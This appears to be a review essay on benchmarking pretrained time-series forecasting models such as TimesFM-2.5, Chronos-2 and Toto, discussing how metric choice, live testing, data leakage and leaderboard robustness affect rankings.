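In *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report*, Gou, Khare and colleagues (2025) scored several models on part of GIFT-Eval, using windows with at least 512 past values and forecasts of up to 128 steps. They divided each score by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The best model again depended on the measure, and Google's TimesFM-2.5, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Datadog's Toto each came first on at least one of the six.

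| Measure | TimesFM-2.5 | Chronos-2 | Toto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSE | 0.511 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| MAE | 0.664 | 0.657 | 0.639 |
| MASE | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.678 |
| sMAPE | 0.942 | 1.040 | 0.949 |
| CRPS | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.509 |
| Interval score | 0.523 | 0.469 | 0.508 |

The interval score depends on the width of a model's 95% interval and how often the outcome falls outside it. Toto leads on MAE and Chronos-2 on MASE, although both measures use absolute errors and the same reference. This is probably because MASE divides each window's error by a typical naive error before averaging, which gives more weight to the quiet windows. When Gou and colleagues added the windows with shorter histories, Chronos-2 led on four of the six measures and Toto on none.

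A forecast can also score well while missing much of the variation in a series. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast with a MASE of 0.66 that misses the spikes in the series. On highly variable series, the pretrained models tended to forecast nearly constant lines, which can score well on both MASE and the CRPS. The scores alone don't show whether a model has learned the pattern or is only predicting a safe value near the middle.

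A model that occasionally fails badly can have a better average rank than another model but a worse average error. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a benchmark that pairs 190 series with related text such as news events. In one method, a language model revises a TimesFM-2.5 forecast using the text. The revised forecasts had a better average rank than TimesFM-2.5 alone (5.63 against 5.76) but a worse normalised MASE (0.653 against 0.645). Their errors were more spread out, with more severe outliers, which hardly affect ranks.

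No averaging method corrects for a model having seen the test data during training. Liu and colleagues scored forecasts of Google search trends before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. The MASE of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.514 to 0.594 and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.606 to 0.681. The errors of two pretrained time-series models, whose training data did not include these series, rose by less than 2%. The later period was therefore hardly harder to forecast, and the language models had probably seen some of the earlier values.

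### LiveHouse-TS: forecasts of data that do not exist yet

A live benchmark avoids this problem by asking for forecasts before the outcomes happen. For *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 17 public data streams, including river flow, Bitcoin prices and Wikipedia page views. They report results for the ten most complete streams over about a month in mid-2026. They ranked eight pretrained models and four classical methods on each stream and averaged the ranks.

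| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, MAPE | Average rank, CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 6.45 | 3.15 |
| Toto | 10.70 | 5.05 | 2.95 |

Toto came last of the twelve models on RMSE but second on the CRPS. This is partly because Wen and colleagues use each model's mean forecast for RMSE and its median forecast for MAPE. Toto's forecast distributions have heavy tails, so a few extreme values may pull the mean far from the median. On hourly Bitcoin prices, its RMSE was $1,162 against $484 for Chronos-2, but their MAPEs were almost the same, at 1.1% and 1.0%.

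On the data sampled every six minutes, Sundial ranked second by RMSE and seventh by MAPE, while Toto ranked seventh by RMSE and second by MAPE. The data contain only one series, the water level at a San Francisco tide station. In a sample, the level ranged from −0.04 to 1.84. An error of 0.1 counts as 200% when the level is 0.05 and as 6% when it is 1.8, so MAPE mostly measures accuracy around low tide. Wen and colleagues write that they use MAPE only where values stay away from zero, but this series doesn't meet that condition. RMSE is the better measure here unless the user cares mainly about low water.

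They also rank the models by horizon. The table gives each model's rank by RMSE, with its rank by MAPE in brackets:

| Model | 7 steps | 24 steps | 60 steps | 72 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2 (5) | 1 (6) | 1 (1) | 7 (1) |
| Chronos-2 | 1 (3) | 2 (5) | 3 (4) | 8 (7) |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 5 (3) | 1 (5) |
| Sundial | 6 (6) | 9 (7) | 2 (6) | 4 (11) |
| Toto | 12 (8) | 12 (2) | 7 (2) | 12 (4) |

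The table's columns differ in dataset as well as horizon, so they can't show whether TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are good at short range and Moirai-2.0, a Salesforce model, at long range. Only the 24-step column covers more than one series. The 7-step column is daily page views, the 60-step column is the same water level, and the 72-step column is wave height at one buoy. In hours, the order of the horizons is almost reversed, because seven daily steps are a week and 72 ten-minute steps are half a day. Even on the water level, the table ranks Sundial sixth by MAPE instead of seventh, probably because its MAPE (60.0%) was almost the same as TiRex's (59.1%).

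Wen and colleagues' main claim is that live testing reverses the usual rankings. Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. On the live benchmark, LiveHouse-TS, Moirai-2.0 and Toto lead, while Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 rank lowest among the pretrained models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the data over time, which they think some models handle better than others.

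Their own figures suggest a different cause. For the flow of the Potomac River, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 both have a MAPE of 0.9%, but their CRPS values are 0.139 and 0.008. If both CRPS values were fractions of the flow, Chronos-2 would need a central forecast accurate to 1% and a standard deviation of about 60%. More likely, the benchmark divided the two models' scores by different quantities or calculated them on different forecasts. The same gap separates Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the four classical methods from the other five models on several series.

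Two results in the paper also contradict the reversal. In four weekly CRPS rankings, the lead shifted among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. When Wen and colleagues compared pairs of models only on forecasts that both had made, Chronos-2 ranked first on the CRPS and TiRex second. Live testing protects well against leaked data, but this evidence doesn't show that it changes which models are best.

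### How secure is first place?

Oh (2026), in *Position*, asked how much a lead on a leaderboard usually proves. He took ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables of data and time series, and compared every pair among the top models (up to 20 per leaderboard). In each pair, the model with the better average score was the winner. He then applied three checks:

- Effect size: the average gap between the two models must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across datasets.
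- Consistency: the winner must be better on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Robustness: reversing the result must require removing more than 20% of the datasets, starting with those that favour the winner most.

Of 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) failed at least one check. The failure rate was below half on four of the ten leaderboards, and the lowest was 39%, on a test of language models in 57 school and professional subjects.

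Time series had the highest rates. Oh used TSFM-Bench, a benchmark of pretrained forecasting models, with 14 models on 72 datasets, and scored the same forecasts by MAE and by MSE:

| Measure | Fails effect size | Fails consistency | Fails robustness | Fails at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| MSE | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

In a typical pair of models, the one with the lower average MSE was better on only 54% of the datasets. Oh's explanation is that squaring lets one unusual dataset dominate the average, as in the first M-competition. He compared plain averages of the scores, so his results apply more directly to the standard long-horizon tables than to leaderboards that use ratios and geometric means.

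The robustness check is harsher than it looks because it removes only datasets that help the winner. If the gaps between two models follow a normal distribution across datasets, removing a fifth of the datasets can reverse the result whenever the effect size is below 0.35, so the effect-size threshold of 0.2 is almost redundant. With 72 independent datasets, chance would rarely produce an effect size of 0.35, which is about three standard errors from zero. Some of the leads that Oh counts as fragile are therefore probably real but uneven across datasets.

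This also explains why more data doesn't help. Oh found similar failure rates on the language test whether he used 7 subjects or all 57. A larger benchmark measures the average gap between models more precisely, but it doesn't make a model that is better on half the datasets better on the rest.

### The case for one headline score

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that it lets people compare models. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that the standard test made results more comparable, and Oh agrees that an engineer with a deadline can reasonably pick the model with the best average. A fixed formula also limits what researchers can choose after seeing their results. Roque and colleagues, cited by Oh, found that selecting the right datasets can make most forecasting methods look like the best.

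Agreement between leaderboards supports this defence. GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME put the same three models at the top, although TIME used mostly fresh data. All three rankings used the CRPS, so their agreement doesn't show whether another measure would favour the same models. It does suggest that a headline score can identify a group of good models, though the score is much less reliable for deciding which of them is best.

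Oh proposes keeping the score but saying that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of calling it state of the art, and also reporting its win rate and effect size. This requires no new experiments. fev-bench already publishes confidence intervals for its win rates, which show that many gaps between top models could be due to chance.

Someone choosing a model for particular data needs to know more than its overall rank. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TimesFM-2.5 had the fourth-lowest normalised MASE of 13 methods, but it ranked first in two of the 19 subject areas and tenth in two others, including exchange rates.
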